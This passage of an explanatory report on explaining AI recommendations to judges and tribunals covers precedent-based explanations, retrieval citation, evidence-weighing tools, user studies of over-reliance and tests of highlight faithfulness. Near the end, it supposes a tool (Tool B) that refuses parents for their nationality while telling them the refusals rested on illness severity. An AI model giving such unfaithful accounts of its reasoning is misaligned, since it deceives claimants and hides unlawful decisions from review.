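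Here z is a training case and z′ is the case to explain. The loss, ℓ, is high when the model gives a low probability to the outcome of a case. The gradient, ∇ℓ, shows how the loss would change if each of the model's internal weights changed slightly, and H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around its lowest point. If the result is negative, giving case z more importance in training would raise the probability the model gives to the outcome of z′. The formula assumes that training found the best possible weights, which is only roughly true of a neural network.

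An influential training case looks like a precedent, but it is part of a causal explanation. The method selects it for its effect on the model, whether or not it is legally relevant to the new dispute. For Tarnwick's complaint, the most influential case might be a different kind of dispute that the same law firm won. A panellist expecting a precedent would be puzzled, and that puzzlement could be the first sign that something is wrong with the recommendation.

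Valvoda and Cotterell compared influential cases with the precedents that judges at the European Court of Human Rights used. They sorted precedents by whether the judge *applied* them, reaching the same outcome, or *distinguished* them, reaching a different outcome because the cases differed in some important way. They defined a precedent both narrowly, as a case that the judgment cites, and broadly, as any earlier case in which the applicant invoked the same articles of the Convention.

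The highest rank correlation was 0.18, for the broad definition and earlier cases in which the Court had also found a violation. This is weak evidence of reasoning from precedent, because almost any classifier learns most about a violation of an article from other violations of that article. For distinguished precedents, the correlations ranged from −0.026 to 0.020, so there was little sign that the models used cases that had the opposite outcome.

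For the cases that judges actually cited, no correlation exceeded 0.013. The correlations are low partly because a judgment cites only a few of the thousands of earlier cases. If it cited 3 out of 3,000, a model whose three most influential cases were exactly those three would have a correlation of only about 0.05. The result is still poor by that standard, but less so than when compared with 1.

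Better outcome predictions did not mean closer agreement with judges on precedents. The model with the highest F1 score for outcomes (0.68) had an overall correlation of 0.085 with judges' precedents, while the model with the lowest (0.64) had a correlation of 0.137. Valvoda and Cotterell suggest building the choice of precedents into the model, so that it has to select cases before predicting an outcome. They used small BERT-type models, and a court that rents a commercial language model could not repeat the analysis without the model's training data.

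### Authorities that a language model cites

Most current tools that cite authorities use *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software searches a collection of documents, adds the most relevant ones to the language model's input, and instructs the model to base its answer on them. The retrieved text can therefore affect the recommendation, unlike cases that a separate search adds afterwards. Establishing whether it affected a particular recommendation requires a further test.

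Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues (2025), in *NyayaRAG*, tried this on appeals to the Supreme Court of India. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, different combinations of material about a case and asked it to predict whether the appeal succeeded and to explain why. Legal experts rated a sample of the explanations from 1 to 10 for factual accuracy, legal relevance and completeness. These are the results for appeals with a single outcome:

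| What the model received | Correct predictions | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the whole judgment | 62.3% | 5.2 |
| The same, with statutes | 67.1% | 5.5 |
| The same, with precedents | 61.7% | 4.6 |
| Facts only | 51.1% | 4.5 |
| Facts, statutes and precedents | 50.6% | 3.9 |

The top three rows are of little use for judging how such a tool would perform on a pending case, because the summaries cover the court's reasoning and were even supposed to include its ruling. The inputs in the bottom two rows are closer to what an adjudicator's tool would have, and with those the model's predictions were about as accurate as chance. Adding the law to the facts did not improve its predictions, and the experts rated the explanations lower.

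Even in the bottom row, the tool had information that would not be available in a pending case, because it took those statutes and precedents from the citations in the court's own judgment instead of searching for them. Nigam and colleagues did use a search for another combination, which added the three most similar past cases to the summary of the judgment. The experts gave its explanations 4.9, slightly less than the 5.2 for the summary alone. The published accuracy figures for this combination are the same as those for cited precedents, except that the figures for two groups of appeals are swapped. This looks like a copying error, so the figures don't show whether the search helped.

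*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) reports much better ratings. Its system breaks an Indian appeal document into separate decisions and records the issue, decision-maker, result and reasons for each. It then writes an explanation under fixed headings, including the applicable law and precedents. Three practising advocates rated 25 explanations from each of four language models from 1 to 5. The best model, GPT-4o mini, scored 4.57 for clarity, 4.96 for linking the facts to the outcome and 4.37 for usefulness.

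Vichara does not look for law outside the document, and its prediction step is closer to reading. It picks out what the present court decided, summarises the ruling, and compares the summary with what the appellant wanted. Lawyers should like its explanations because they restate the court's reasons. Even with the court's decision to read, Vichara with GPT-4o mini got the outcome wrong in about 18% of the 3,044 cases in the larger test set.

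The advocates' ratings also did not follow accuracy. On that test set, Vichara was right 77% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B and 69% with Mistral 7B, but the advocates rated Mistral's explanations higher on all three measures. For linking the facts to the outcome, for example, they gave Mistral's explanations 4.44 and Llama's 3.77. Twenty-five explanations per model is a small sample, but the result suggests that a high rating mostly measures plausibility.

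Neither system's ratings measure how often a tool invents an authority. Retrieval makes invention less likely, because the model has real documents to cite, but the model can still misstate what a real case decided or cite the case for a point it doesn't support. Stanford researchers tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and counted both kinds of error, along with plain mistakes of law. The most reliable tools erred in roughly one answer in six and the least reliable in about one in three. The products and their underlying models have changed since, so these figures are probably out of date. A misdescribed case is harder to catch than an invented one, because the link works and only someone who reads the decision will notice the error.

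### Evidence for each outcome, without a recommendation

All the tools described so far, except HYPO and CATO, start from one outcome and explain it. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that this encourages people to fixate on that outcome. He compares two friends who give advice. Bluster always says what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and tells you what counts for and against it. When Miller described them in a talk, only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster.

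Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, in which a tool behaves like Prudence. His example is a doctor examining a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The tool narrows these to three without indicating which is most likely, and the doctor chooses one to explore. For basal cell carcinoma, the tool reports that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then ask for the same information about the other two.

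A tool needs some way to decide what counts as evidence and how strong it is. Le, Miller and colleagues, in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called *weight of evidence*:

weight of fact x for outcome h = log [ P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false) ]

A positive weight supports the outcome and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose an offer to sell appears in 40% of complaints that succeeded and 10% of those that failed. Its weight in favour of transfer is log(0.40/0.10), or 1.39. Suppose also that the holder has run a business under the disputed name in 5% of successful complaints and 40% of failed ones. The weight of that fact is log(0.05/0.40), or −2.08. In a complaint with both facts and no others, the weights would add up to −0.69, so the evidence would be slightly against transfer.

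A predictive model would also take into account that most complaints succeed. If 90% do, the starting odds of 9 to 1 add log 9, or 2.20, bringing the total to 1.51, which corresponds to an 82% probability of transfer. A panel should arguably ignore those starting odds, because other complainants' victories do not prove anything about this complaint. Displaying the weights without a recommendation leaves out the starting odds, which a single probability would mix in with the evidence.

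However, weight of evidence measures how often a fact accompanies an outcome, not whether the fact is legally relevant. If Tarnwick's law firm had filed 6% of the successful complaints and 2% of the failed ones, its name would have a weight of 1.10 in favour of transfer, nearly as much as the offer to sell. Le and colleagues deal with this by multiplying each weight by a number that a domain expert chooses to reflect the fact's importance. A clinician can set this number to zero for dense hair in a picture of a lesion, and someone has to do the same for the law firm's name.

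The simplest way to calculate the weights also treats facts as independent. A complaint that mentions an offer to sell usually mentions a price too, so adding the two weights would count much of the same evidence twice.

A tool can still favour one outcome after its recommendation is removed. If it lists six points for transfer and one against, the panellist can guess what it would have recommended. Its choice of points may also depend on something improper, such as a claimant's nationality. Without a recommendation, a tester who changes the nationality to check for this has no single number to compare and would have to compare the lists.

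Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than accepting one. He recommends the approach for important decisions that a person makes infrequently and has time to consider. A contested domain-name case fits that description better than an unemployment appeal that a referee is supposed to finish in five minutes. Early experiments conflict. Participants in the study by Le and colleagues made better decisions when they were given evidence for each option, but *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement.

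HYPO had already provided much of what Miller asks for. It generated arguments for the owner of the trade secret and then for the defendant, and left the decision to the reader.

### What moved the model and what supports the outcome

A piece of information can support an outcome in law, affect the model's prediction, do both, or do neither. Tarnwick's complaint contains an example of each. The offer to sell and its price are good evidence of bad faith, and they also raise the probability of transfer in the tool's formula. The holder's lack of a licence supports transfer but does not affect the prediction. The law firm's name has the largest effect on the prediction but is not evidence for transfer. The date on the complaint neither supports transfer nor affects the prediction.

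The table shows which of these a panellist could learn about from each kind of explanation, if the explanation worked as intended.

| Kind of explanation | Offer and price (support transfer, moved the model) | No licence (supports transfer, did not move it) | Law firm's name (moved it, supports nothing) | Filing date (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful highlight | Marked | Not marked | Marked | Not marked |
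| Factors from a two-stage tool | Listed | Listed | Not listed, but can act through the first step | Not listed |
| Retrieved rules and cases | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Influential training cases | Perhaps, through a case with a similar offer | Unlikely to appear | Perhaps, through a case from the same firm | Unlikely to appear |
| Evidence for each outcome | Listed | Listed | Listed only if the designer lets it count | Not listed |

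A faithful highlight does not distinguish the offer from the law firm's name, because both influenced the model's output. A list of retrieved authorities likewise does not distinguish the offer from the missing licence, because both support transfer. A panellist therefore needs both kinds of explanation to tell all four items apart. Together, they show that the firm's name is the only highlighted text that no rule or earlier case makes relevant.

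The two-stage tool is a partial exception. It would be a different model from the one in the formula, and its readable second step would show whether the missing licence changed its own result. It can therefore distinguish the effect of the offer from that of the licence without a highlight, as long as the first step found both correctly. It cannot show whether the firm's name had an effect, because none of its factors could include the name.

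Something that does not support transfer can also count against it. Suppose the holder files the email in which Tarnwick asked him to name a price, and the model does not use it. A faithful highlight leaves the email unmarked, just like the filing date. A tool that retrieves authorities for the outcome it recommends need not mention the email either. The panellist would find it in a list of evidence for each outcome, or in the reply that a program like HYPO constructs for the other side.

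## Do explanations help adjudicators decide better?

A panellist who had both highlights and evidence for Tarnwick's complaint could in principle notice the law firm's influence, but people may not use explanations that well. The developers of SCALE, the domain-name system that looks for factors, first tried a simpler model that predicted outcomes and highlighted case text according to its attention weights. *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* reports that in an evaluation with 61 people, these highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of their decisions.

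An experiment with 61 people can miss a useful effect. If half of them had seen highlights and half had not, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large effect to expect from highlighting text. Branting nevertheless concluded in 2020 that the approach had "proved ineffective for decision support" and argued for two-stage models. In the same paper, Branting criticises the field for having too few user studies, but considers it very probable that useful systems must have two stages, whatever such studies find. The paper reports no user experiment to support this.

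### What counts as help

An explanation can make adjudicators more accurate, faster, or more confident in their decisions. It can also help with *appropriate reliance*, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Following wrong advice is *over-reliance*, and rejecting right advice is *under-reliance*. Researchers often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another.

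Suppose a panellist decides 100 domain-name complaints, each with one right answer. The tool recommends the right outcome in 70 and the wrong one in 30. These are her invented results without and with explanations:

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the tool when it is right | 56 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Follows the tool when it is wrong | 12 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
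| Agrees with the tool | 68 | 82 |
| Decides correctly | 56 + 18 = 74 | 63 + 11 = 74 |
| Average time per complaint | 20 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

With explanations, the adjudicator works faster, feels surer and agrees with the tool more often, but she still gets 26 complaints wrong. Her errors from rejecting right advice fall from 14 to 7, while those from following wrong advice rise from 12 to 19. This could matter to the losing parties, because her own mistakes may affect anyone, while the tool's errors may all affect people who face a particular law firm.

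The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the tool is right. The explanations raised the share of right recommendations she followed from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong ones from 40% to 63%. With a tool that was right 90% of the time, the same shifts would raise her correct decisions from 78 to about 85 in every 100. With a tool that was right only half the time, her correct decisions would fall from 70 to about 63. Explanations like these have the same effect as telling her to trust the tool more. To improve her judgement, they would have to make her follow more of the right recommendations without following more of the wrong ones.

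Over-reliance is hard to measure, because someone who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from earlier research that addresses this problem. Participants answer once unaided, then see the recommendation and answer again. The experimenters count how often right advice corrects a wrong first answer, and how often participants keep a right first answer despite wrong advice.

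### Highlights and reading speed

Highlights have worked better in tasks that mostly involve finding things in a long document. At Thomson Reuters, the legal publisher, editors with legal training summarise the allegations in new court complaints, and a model now drafts the summaries for them to check. In *Towards Explainable AI*, Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021) timed two of these editors reviewing drafts with attention highlights, with source highlights and with no highlights. Attention highlights shaded each word of the complaint according to the model's attention weights. Source highlights marked the sentences whose wording overlapped most with the summary, whether or not the model had relied on them.

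The median review took 83 seconds with attention highlights and 148 seconds without them. Source highlights made almost no difference (118 seconds compared with 120).

The experiment had only two editors, and their speed varied considerably for reasons other than the highlights. The test of source highlights came three weeks after the test of attention highlights and used different complaints. Between the two tests, one editor's median time without highlights fell from 132 seconds to 72, a drop almost as large as the saving that attention highlights seemed to produce.

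The editors also said that attention highlights made them trust the summaries more, but their confidence depended partly on a mistaken idea of what the highlights covered. One said the shading showed that the system "did look at whole case". This was wrong for long complaints, because the designers had attention scores only for about the first 4,800 words and set the rest to zero. An editor also reported feeling confident that a complaint mentioned no injuries, because the highlights would have shown them. But an injury described near the end of a longer complaint could not have been highlighted.

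Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested the same tool on 206 students from nine American law schools. They randomly assigned each student to receive a one-sentence AI summary, attention highlights, both or neither. Everyone read the same three complaints, about race discrimination at work, a breach of a company's operating agreement, and debt collection. With each complaint in view, the students answered multiple-choice questions about its facts and legal claims, said whether the plaintiff should win, and gave their reasons.

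Students with only highlights finished in just under 16 minutes on average, 30% faster than the 22 minutes taken by students with no AI help. The summary alone saved no time. Students with both highlights and the summary took longer than those with only highlights, although the evidence for that difference is weak. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. The students' views on whether the plaintiff should win did not shift, and those with highlights did not write shorter reasons.

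This is the best evidence that highlighting saves lawyers time, but it has limits. The test that found accuracy equal across groups could rule out only differences larger than about seven percentage points. The experimenters preregistered their plans without predicting a result, and chose the speed comparisons afterwards. They also selected complaints for which two lawyers had judged the AI summary ready to publish, which was true of 58 in a sample of 100. Since no student saw a bad summary, the experiment could not measure appropriate reliance. The tool also did not recommend who should win.

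The experimenters also changed the plaintiff's name in one complaint, which was Thomas Stephens for some students and Juan Lopez for others. The change made no difference, but two people who later tried the task could not remember the name, so most students probably never noticed it.

One worry about highlights is that readers will skip everything else. *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023) recorded once per second which lines of the complaint were on a student's screen. It compared students who had a summary and highlights with students who had only the summary. Both groups divided their time among the parts of each complaint in nearly the same proportions. In one of the three complaints, highlights seemed to make students move through the text more uniformly.

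The result is mildly reassuring, but the comparison leaves out the students who saved the most time, those who had highlights without a summary. A screen also shows many lines at once, so a reader could jump between highlighted phrases without scrolling differently.

The time savings and the disappointing result with 61 people come from different tasks, so they are compatible. Highlights can quickly lead a reader to a date or an allegation, which the reader can then confirm at a glance. But to decide who should win, the reader has to weigh what they find, and highlights don't help with that.

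### When the model is wrong

An experiment can measure appropriate reliance only if some of the advice is wrong. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues ran such an experiment with non-disclosure agreements. Participants read an agreement and decided whether it supported a given statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. They had degrees in law and administration and worked in legal functions. An earlier check had shown that such people do the task well when they have enough time, so the experimenters limited participants to seven minutes per statement to make the model's help useful.

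After a short wait, participants could choose to see the model's answer and its confidence. They then gave their own answer. In two versions of the experiment, they next saw an explanation and could change their answer. One explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the model. The other showed the three training examples that most influenced it, each with its correct label. Between 35 and 40 people took part in each version, with up to six statements each.

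The fairest comparison is with an otherwise identical version without an explanation. In all three, participants learned the official answer after each decision. On the confidence scale, 3 means moderately confident and 4 means highly confident.

| Explanation | Participants correct when the model was right | Participants correct when the model was wrong | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 26.9% | 3.6 |
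| Highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% | 3.9 |
| Influential training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% | 3.8 |

These people resemble the invented panellist. With explanations, they were right slightly more often when the model was right, wrong more often when it was wrong, and slightly more confident. Their overall performance hardly changed. The percentages in the third column are consistent with counts as small as 7 out of 26 and 4 out of 27, so the apparent rise in over-reliance could easily be chance. The experiment does show that neither explanation produced a clear benefit, even for people with relevant training.

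In every version, participants with the model's help scored at least 9.5 points lower on the F1 measure than the model alone, which raises the question of why people were making these decisions at all. They asked to see the model's answer for only a little over half of the statements. Learning the official answer after each decision helped them more than either explanation. It raised their accuracy on statements the model got right from 77% to 84%.

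In a second study, 43 people were warned that the model was probably wrong, then reviewed only statements that it had got wrong. Many said the highlights helped them find the relevant clause, even though the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. This fits the time savings at Thomson Reuters. It also means that a highlight on the right clause is poor evidence that the recommendation is right.

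These participants scored only 34 out of 100, but several disputed the official answers. One of the researchers checked 29 responses and sided with the participant against the official answer in 11. The participants' score on those 29 then rose from 35 to 79. The researcher had read the participants' reasons first, and those reasons may have influenced the review. Even so, measured accuracy on the hardest items depended heavily on who wrote the answer key. Accuracy must be even harder to measure in adjudication, where a court may accept either outcome in a close case.

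Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suggest that humans review only the cases a model is likely to get wrong. Perfect sorting would cut the time to review their 2,091 test items from 123 hours to 14. But their best sorting model caught only 30% of the errors, and two others caught fewer when the researchers also gave them the highlights. An agency adopting this plan would also let the tool decide the remaining cases alone, which German law restricts.

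### Withholding the recommendation

In Le and colleagues' experiment on showing evidence for every outcome, 302 members of the public judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high, based on six features such as its age and location. One group saw the tool's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but was not told the recommendation or which price the evidence concerned. The third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices. Everyone judged 12 houses, and the tool was wrong about six of them.

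| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Same answer as the tool when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Different answer from the tool when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

Showing people evidence for every price reduced their agreement with the tool's errors by about 20 percentage points and took no measurable extra time. It also made them disagree more often when the tool was right, but this increase was smaller. Hiding the recommendation while showing only one side's evidence worked worst, because people could not tell what the evidence was for and often ignored it.

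The gain in decision quality is harder to interpret. Participants divided 100 points among the three prices by how likely they thought each was. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, so it reflects both accuracy and confidence. The improvement from 0.29 to 0.27 could mean that people were right more often, or only that they were less sure when they were wrong. An adjudicator who feels less sure may look at the case again, but this doesn't help the losing party unless the decision changes.

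The tool was wrong half the time, which also favoured the group that saw all the evidence. Few agencies would buy such a tool. If people kept the same habits with a tool that was right 90% of the time, those who saw a recommendation would answer at least 74% of questions correctly, and those who saw evidence for every price would answer at most 73% correctly. People might well change their habits with a better tool, but the experiment cannot show how.

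A model's evidence can also mislead people when it is wrong, even if they see evidence for every outcome. In a follow-up, 95 other people did the same task and explained their choices. For one house, all the evidence for "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". Participants chose medium, but the house was in the high group.

Le and colleagues also summarise earlier research on having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation. An agency could do something similar by asking its officials to record a provisional outcome first. Committing first tends to reduce over-reliance on the AI. In studies with radiologists, however, those who answered first were less likely to take the AI's advice even when it was more accurate than they were.

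### Few judges, fewer officials

None of these experiments reports results for sitting judges, tribunal members or benefits officials. The participants closest to adjudicators were two editors, about 200 contract reviewers and 206 students, nearly half of them in their first year. The students' task resembles what a law clerk does before a judge reads the file, so the finding on speed may carry over to clerks, but it is a weaker guide to how a judge would treat a recommendation to deny a claim.

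Researchers have studied real judges, but with risk scores rather than explanations, in work reviewed by Nielsen and colleagues in *Building a Better Lawyer*. Virginia gave its judges scores in 2002 to help divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison. The judges were more lenient than the scores indicated with young defendants and harsher with Black defendants, and the overall rate of imprisonment did not fall. Preliminary results from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019, showed that scores had little effect on decisions before trial. In a similar trial in Polk County, Iowa, scores made some decisions more lenient and others harsher, but did not change how often defendants reoffended. After Travis County, Texas, introduced scores in 2013, judges detained fewer people before trial, as the county had intended.

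An earlier study of practitioners who had to use risk tools estimated that about half complied only formally and often decided otherwise. The volunteers who judged house prices, by contrast, tended to follow the tool too readily. If explanations make people agree with a tool more often, they would correct judges who ignore good scores but mislead officials who already accept bad ones. Without experiments on adjudicators, nobody knows which group they resemble, and the answer may differ between a judge with a day for a motion and a Nevada referee with five minutes for an appeal.

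Experiments also leave out much of what shapes a judge's decision. Participants' decisions did not affect anyone's liberty or income, and no appeal court would read their reasons. They usually used a tool for less than half an hour, which is too short to learn where it fails. Judges' behaviour can also change over months. Research has found that the effects of risk scores fade after a court introduces them, probably because judges return to their old habits.

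An experiment with adjudicators would need a different measure for close cases, where accuracy has no clear meaning. Researchers could take files on which a court would uphold either decision, and randomly show half of the adjudicators a recommendation to grant and the other half a recommendation to refuse. The difference between the two groups' grant rates would measure how far the recommendations influenced them. Adding explanations in a second test would show whether they increase that difference. The files could come from closed cases, so the experiment would not affect anyone's claim.

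### Trust and the decision to appeal

People who lose a case also respond to explanations. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release on ResponseSource, describes a study of 859 UK adults by researchers at University College Dublin's Smurfit business school and Trinity College Dublin. Participants imagined losing a court case decided with AI assistance. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none.

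On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 after a general explanation and to 4.33 after a specific one. Participants who received an explanation felt that the court had treated them with more respect, and this feeling accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

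These are large shifts, although the press release's headline overstates the resulting trust. Even with an explanation, people on average rated reliability near the middle of the scale and emotional trust below it, and they were still more inclined to appeal than not. They had not actually lost anything, so a real litigant with a lawyer's bill and a deadline might react differently.

The content of the explanation seems to have mattered little in the study. A general account of how the tool works reduced the losing party's intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 for an account of how the AI had reached its recommendation, even though a general account gives them no new information about whether their own case went wrong. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, point out that people need to understand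 a system's purpose and use, as well as how it weighs its inputs, to decide whether and how to contest its decision. A general explanation can cover purpose and use, but in the study it discouraged appeals without helping anyone judge whether they had good grounds for one.

Fewer appeals can be a benefit if the explanation is faithful. Suppose a parent learns that a refusal depended on the child's age, and that nothing else in the file would have changed the decision. The parent avoids a hopeless appeal, and the tribunal has more time for other people. The parent also has good reason to trust the process more.

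An unfaithful explanation can also reassure claimants without good reason. The municipality's Tool B recommended refusing 30 parents because they were foreign, but explained each refusal by the severity of the illness. If even a few of the parents decide not to appeal because of those letters, unlawful refusals escape the review that might have exposed them. This also harms later claimants, because an agency that sees few appeals may conclude that the tool works well. If the letters were faithful, the parents would learn that their nationality had changed the result. Their trust would collapse and most would appeal, which is the right outcome.

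How much this matters depends partly on what appeals are for. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* finds that the value of a litigant's ability to contest judicial AI differs across utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories of procedural justice. Someone who values appeals for the errors they correct should object to a false explanation only when it hides an error. On a relational view, which stresses how a court treats the people before it, the gain in perceived respect in the Dublin study looks like a benefit in itself. But a litigant who feels respected because of a false explanation has not received the respect they believe they have, even if the ruling is correct.

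The Dublin results don't show whether participants were right to be calm, since they had no case file and no way of knowing whether an appeal would succeed. A more informative study would give people some sound rulings and some that contain an error, with explanations that either reveal the error or hide it. A useful explanation would reduce appeals against the sound rulings and increase appeals against the flawed ones.

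## How can highlighted text be tested for faithfulness?

Someone who gives up an appeal because of an explanation is trusting it to be faithful, and nobody can check that just by reading it. Asking lawyers which passages justify the outcome and counting how many of them the tool also highlighted measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, explain why no human judgement of a highlight, including this comparison, can measure faithfulness.

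People cannot judge whether highlighted text is faithful unless they already know what the model relied on, in which case they would not need the explanation. Lawyers can mark the text the model should have used, but a faithful explanation has to show the text it did use, and the two are most likely to differ when the model is wrong. Lawyers' marks are also an inconsistent standard, since the two experts in the study by Xu and colleagues agreed with each other only weakly.

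Better decisions by users do not prove that highlights are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when its model is right and random punctuation when its model is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the odd ones and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and believes the explanation shows how the model reached it.

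A test of faithfulness has to compare the highlight with the model's behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the test must be able to refute the explanation. The paper cites earlier work on methods that give the same explanation even after researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers. Suppose a tester randomises the weights of the tool in the domain-name case, so that its outputs become meaningless, and the method still highlights "offered to sell". The highlight reflects the method or the text, and a panellist can learn nothing about the model from it.

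### Keeping the highlights and removing them

The most common tests run the model on altered copies of the text. *Sufficiency* tests whether the highlighted text alone reproduces the model's output, and *comprehensiveness* tests whether removing the highlighted text weakens it. Namazov and colleagues use these formulas, in which p is the probability that the model gives to the outcome it predicted from the full text:

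sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(highlights alone))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without highlights))

Higher is better for both. The "max" means that if an alteration raises the probability, the formula treats it as no change.

These raw scores can mislead, because a model gives each outcome some probability even when the text is blank. If blank text gets 0.85 and the full text 0.90, a useless highlight can have a sufficiency of 0.95. The normalised versions correct for this by computing the sufficiency of blank text first:

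blank score = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(blank text))

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − blank score) / (1 − blank score)

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / (1 − blank score)

Suppose a second tool, with a different model from the one in the earlier formula, also gives transfer a probability of 0.90 on Tarnwick's full complaint. It gives 0.80 on the highlights alone, 0.60 with the highlights removed and 0.50 on blank text. The calculation is then:

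| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 1 − (0.90 − 0.80) | 0.90 |
| Blank score | 1 − (0.90 − 0.50) | 0.60 |
| Normalised sufficiency | (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) | 0.75 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.90 − 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.30 / (1 − 0.60) | 0.75 |

The whole complaint raises the probability by 0.40 over blank text. The highlights alone raise it by 0.30, and removing them from the complaint lowers it by 0.30, so both scores are 0.75. The scores can differ. If the probability with the highlights removed had been 0.80, normalised comprehensiveness would have been only 0.25, because the rest of the complaint would have supported the recommendation almost as well.

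A score of 0.75 means little without knowing what random text would score. Suppose the highlights cover 60 of the complaint's 1,200 words. The tester picks 60 words at random, repeats this many times, and finds an average probability of 0.58 on the random words alone and 0.82 with them removed. Both normalised scores are then 0.20, so the highlighted words clearly affect the prediction more than random words do. If random words alone had averaged 0.78, their normalised sufficiency would have been 0.70, and the highlights' 0.75 would be unimpressive. Random words can score this high when a document repeats itself.

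The normalised scores are also undefined when the model is as confident on blank text as on the full text, because the formulas then divide by zero. This can happen when a model favours one outcome even on blank text.

### Results on human-rights cases

Namazov and colleagues ran these tests on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, but first had to build a new dataset because the older ones contained serious errors. In a collection that Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2019, only 1,143 of the 5,263 cases labelled as non-violations really were. Many of the others were inadmissible, so the Court had never ruled on whether a violation occurred. In some, the Court had found a violation, but the labelling software did not recognise the wording.

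For the new dataset, the researchers collected about 390,000 cases from the Court's database up to December 2025 and kept the 89,000 in English with usable records. A legal expert helped them design filters, which left 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. They sampled 1,573 of the violation cases to balance the two outcomes and trained LEGAL-BERT to predict whether the Court found a violation. The model's F1 score was 0.77.

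The study compared two main ways of highlighting the text behind these predictions. MaRC, the learned mask, searches for text that supports the prediction when kept and whose removal weakens it. ISR (instance-specific rationale extraction) tries several scoring methods on each case, including attention and integrated gradients, and chooses the highlights whose removal changes the model's output most. The study also tested the scoring methods separately, with random scores as a baseline.

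| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 from highlights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

MaRC did much better than random text on both tests, but ISR did so only on comprehensiveness. Attention and integrated gradients did no better than random text on either test. On these figures, a court that bought a tool with attention highlights would be showing its judges text that explained the model's confidence about as well as random text would.

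The last column, where attention comes first, doesn't contradict this, because F1 measures agreement with the Court, not with the model. If the model wrongly predicts a violation, a faithful highlight should reproduce that mistake, and F1 counts it as an error. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this problem with using correct answers as the standard.

The model had an F1 of 0.77 on the full text but 0.58 on MaRC's highlights alone. The two scores would have been the same if the highlights had preserved every prediction, so the highlights must have reversed many of them. An average sufficiency of 0.61 therefore does not mean that a particular highlight is reliable.

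The researchers then assessed plausibility. One legal expert, who knew the outcomes, read the facts of ten cases in which the Court had found a violation and marked the passages that supported that finding. Five cases were about fair trials and five about private and family life. A second expert saw only the extracted passages and judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to conclude that one had occurred.

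The second expert found MaRC's highlights neither supportive nor sufficient in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's in nine. Many were fragments, such as "non-enforcement (section 74)" or part of a date. For *Malayevy v. Russia*, which involved the sale of a flat and an eviction, ISR highlighted text such as "m . died . the first", and the expert called the highlights "random words". The first expert's selections were far more useful, although shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 word units against 5,183). That expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, which kept the order of events clear.

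These verdicts come from one person and ten cases, all with the same outcome. Reading the extracts alone was also harder than using a tool would be, since a judge using a tool can look at the words around a highlight. The researchers tried having language models give the verdicts instead, but the models often disagreed with each other. Their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.04 to 0.87, depending on the question, the prompt and the pair of models.

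### High scores for a useless reason

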